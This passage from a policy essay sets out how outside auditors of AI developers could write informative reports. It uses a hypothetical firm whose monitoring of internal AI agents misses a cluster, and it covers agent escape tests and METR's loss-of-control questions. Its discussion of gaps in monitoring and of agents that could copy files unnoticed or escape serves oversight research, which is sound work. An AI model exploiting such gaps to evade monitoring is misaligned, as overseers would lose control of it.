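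For the risk finding, an auditor could describe the worst thing the company's models can plausibly do, which safeguards stand in the way, and how sure the auditor is, without having to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Even the industry accepts that outsiders can do part of this work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among its member developers, suggests that reviewers examine whether a bioweapons test measures the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge of microbiology. A reviewer who did that would find the flaw in the test made up of fifty textbook questions.

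Risk can also be low when compliance is in doubt. METR's review of Anthropic's August report found that risk was low but that the models might already have crossed a warning threshold the company had set for itself. A reader who saw only the threshold finding would be too alarmed, and one who saw only the risk finding wouldn't know that the company may have been slow to notice the warning.

The evidence table needs a column for what the auditor requested but didn't receive. It should also list any findings that changed after the developer read a draft. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions, and readers need to see the changes to judge whether a company influenced them.

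SB 315 requires some description of the evidence and the redactions, but readers can't tell from that which conclusions would still be supported without the redacted evidence. The auditor could mark each conclusion as "stands without it", "weaker without it" or "depends on it". This won't always be easy. METR found that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted content.

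Back-checks have a technical difficulty that Gujarat's chimneys didn't. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model's answers vary from run to run, and that a second team may need a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. Suppose a model has an even chance of passing each of 100 tasks. The standard error of its score is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 5 percentage points

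Two honest teams would then get scores at least 10 points apart roughly one time in six. A regulator who punished auditors for gaps of that size would often punish honest ones, so the second team should run the test several times. To save money, it could repeat only the tests whose results are surprising or close to a danger threshold. The forum says this is already the more common approach.

The report should include dissent from both the audit team and the company. If two of five auditors think a safeguard is inadequate, it should include their view and their reasons. It should also include any request from the company's own security staff for a stronger safeguard.

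Findings should lapse on events that outsiders can see. "This finding lapses when the company releases a more capable model" is more useful than "This finding lapses if circumstances change materially", because a reader can tell whether the finding has lapsed without asking the company.

Forecasts need a scoring rule. A common one, the Brier score, gives each forecast a penalty:

penalty = (forecast − outcome)²

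The penalty for each forecast is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An auditor who gives an event an 80% chance gets a penalty of 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. If an auditor's 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time, the average penalty is 0.16. Over 20 forecasts, luck would typically move that average by about 0.05. Identifying the better auditors would therefore take a few years, which is still much quicker than waiting for catastrophes.

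If an auditor forecasts that a safeguard will probably fail, the company may fix it and make the forecast wrong. Auditors could instead forecast things that a repair wouldn't affect, such as what the company's next model will be able to do or what a check of last year's records will find.

### One flaw, two reports

Suppose a developer called Larch promises in its safety framework to monitor the AI agents that its staff use and to review every alert within 24 hours. Nobody ever connected one of its research clusters (a group of linked computers) to the monitor, and 30% of agent sessions run there. A compliance-style report might read:

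> Larch's framework commits it to monitoring internal AI agents and reviewing alerts within 24 hours. We selected 200 alerts at random from the monitoring system, and staff had reviewed all of them on time. Three employees completed their monitoring training late, and we recommend automatic reminders. Larch has substantially complied with its framework.

An auditor using the eight features might write this instead:

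> Question 4, asked of every developer, is what share of internal agent sessions monitoring covers. We chose 40 sessions at random from Larch's computing bills and looked for them in the monitoring logs. Twelve were missing, all from one cluster. We estimate that monitoring missed 30% of sessions (95% interval: 18% to 45%), and a second team is repeating this check. Larch reviewed its alerts on time but broke its promise to monitor internal agents. An agent on this cluster could probably copy sensitive files without anyone noticing for days. We consider the present risk low because Larch's agents failed at the later steps of an escape in our tests, though one of our five team members considers it moderate because those tests lasted only a week. We saw the bills, the logs and the cluster's design, but Larch would not let us publish the design or interview two engineers. The risk finding depends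 on the design, but the 30% estimate does not. This entry lapses when Larch releases a more capable model, or after six months. We see a 60% chance that Larch's best model will pass our full escape test by next June.

Every sentence in the first report is true, but the auditor would have written the same thing if the monitor had covered every cluster, because an unmonitored agent can't set off an alert. The report's likelihood ratio for this flaw is therefore 1. A reader who thought that one developer in five had a serious monitoring gap should still put the chance that Larch has one at one in five.

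A reader can learn from the second report that the gap exists, roughly how large it is, and how Larch compares with other developers on the same question. A sceptic can dispute the risk finding by arguing that a week of testing was too short. If Larch releases a new model in March, readers will know to stop relying on the finding.

Finding no unmonitored sessions in a sample of 40 would also have been informative. If 30% of all sessions were unmonitored, the chance of that result would be 0.7⁴⁰, or less than one in a million. If 5% were unmonitored, the chance would be about 13% (0.95⁴⁰), so a reader could rule out a large gap in the monitoring but not a small one.

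### Current proposals

METR's approach to transparency, set out on October 14, 2026, lets a company redact non-public information, but METR keeps the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether any finding depends significantly on the redacted material. METR is funded by donations and says on its website that it will disclose any conflict of interest it can't resolve. These terms cover two of the eight features fairly well, though they depend on a company agreeing to them.

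In its proposal for assessing loss-of-control risk, METR comes close to a set of fixed questions. It wants developers to work with it to produce and share evidence on three subjects:

1. **Alignment:** what a developer's internal incidents show, and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment.
2. **Control:** whether the developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm without anyone catching them.
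3. **AI research and development:** how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company.

Larch's missing cluster would come up under the second question. The proposal doesn't cover people using AI to build weapons, which Illinois also counts as a catastrophic risk, so a complete report would need other questions and probably other experts.

Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, for instance, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. A fixed question about benchmark scores could therefore make a poor measure permanent. This is a good reason to ask for evidence, such as how much activity the monitor covers, rather than ask an auditor to certify that a model is aligned.

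According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's overview of current proposals, the companion paper, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), sets out eight factors that outside assessment needs to be effective. The center warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most consequential ways AI creates risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

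That warning also applies to this design. Even with all eight features, a report limited to catastrophic risk would leave out hiring discrimination and most other everyday harms. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine some of those, including addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm. A broader report would serve more people, but it would also give an auditor more harmless topics to fill pages with.

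One firm probably could not do all of this work. Buck Shlegeris distinguishes generating facts, for example by trying to break into a company's systems, from analysing what the facts imply about risk. He thinks the two tasks require quite different skills and sees little benefit in having the same organisation do both. Larch's auditor could hire specialists to test the agents and then write the risk finding itself, as long as the report stated who did what.

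Somebody also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, the board that inspects American financial auditors. It could punish bad auditors, for instance by revoking their accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. They hope a nonprofit could change its methods as fast as AI companies change their models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes combining accreditation with funding, which could also make auditors less dependent on their clients.

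PCAOB inspections seem to have made some auditors too defensive. If a body inspecting AI safety auditors looked mainly for gaps in their paperwork, it might likewise teach them to leave out dissent and uncertain risk findings. Repeating some of their samples and scoring their forecasts would instead give them a reason to be accurate.

### What the design would cost

Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Many answers to fixed questions would avoid both problems. A figure like "monitoring covers 70% of sessions" would be of little use to a rival, but it would alert an attacker, or a misaligned model with access to the news, to a gap in monitoring. Larch's auditor should therefore let the company connect the cluster to monitoring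 before publication, then publish the original finding with the date of the repair.

Deeper access also gives the auditor more secrets to protect. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by accident. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information but considers both incidents near misses. It sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and staff refer to the most sensitive projects only by codename (METR, 2026). A new firm competing on price may be less careful.

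Staff may say less if their words could be made public. Descriptions such as "one of our five team members" or "the head of biosecurity" make a person easy to identify. An auditor can report a reason without naming the person who gave it, but in a small department colleagues will often guess. People may also be guarded because a frank finding can be used later in a lawsuit. Some loss of candour seems unavoidable, and it would probably be worst for internal dissent, which is some of the most valuable evidence.

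Comparability has a similar drawback. Shlegeris argues that it is useful for pressing companies to behave better, but that it gives them more reason to withhold private information. This objection is strongest for voluntary reviews, which a company can withdraw from. An Illinois developer has to take part, but it can still interpret "reasonably necessary" narrowly and take weeks to answer each request.

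The work would also take a lot of people. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks, mostly on one subject. At that rate, five subjects would take about 138 person-weeks, or three people for a year. Covering nine developers would take 27 specialists, not counting those who do back-checks. This estimate is rough and perhaps too high, because a team that already knows a company will work faster on the second subject.

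AI could do some of the work. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. That is sensible, but an auditor who judges a developer using its own model should at least repeat the important steps with a different model.

### A fuller version for regulators

Writing two versions of the report could reduce these drawbacks. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators, and letting outsiders see a summary or a redacted copy. A regulator could then read about Larch's cluster in detail while the public saw only the coverage figure. Staff might also speak more freely if their comments went no further than the regulator.

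Illinois would have to change its law to require this, and it would need people who can understand the full report. An agency without AI specialists might file it away, and the developer could still tell the public that the state had received everything.

If the reports were confidential, the public couldn't check the regulator's judgement or the auditor's. If METR had shown Anthropic's private wording about its research speed-up only to an official, readers would still have just the public version. Outside scientists couldn't dispute the reasoning, and other developers couldn't learn from Larch's mistake. Cotra also argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements they can't examine, and a report that only one agency reads does little to change that.

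Two rules would recover some of the information lost to redaction. One would require the regulator to state publicly whether the redacted version gives a fair picture of the full one, which would make a misleading redaction riskier for the developer. The other would make redactions expire after a fixed period unless the developer justified them again. Details of how AI sped up Anthropic's research in 2026 will probably be little use to its rivals by 2029, but a method for getting past a bioweapons filter could stay dangerous for much longer.
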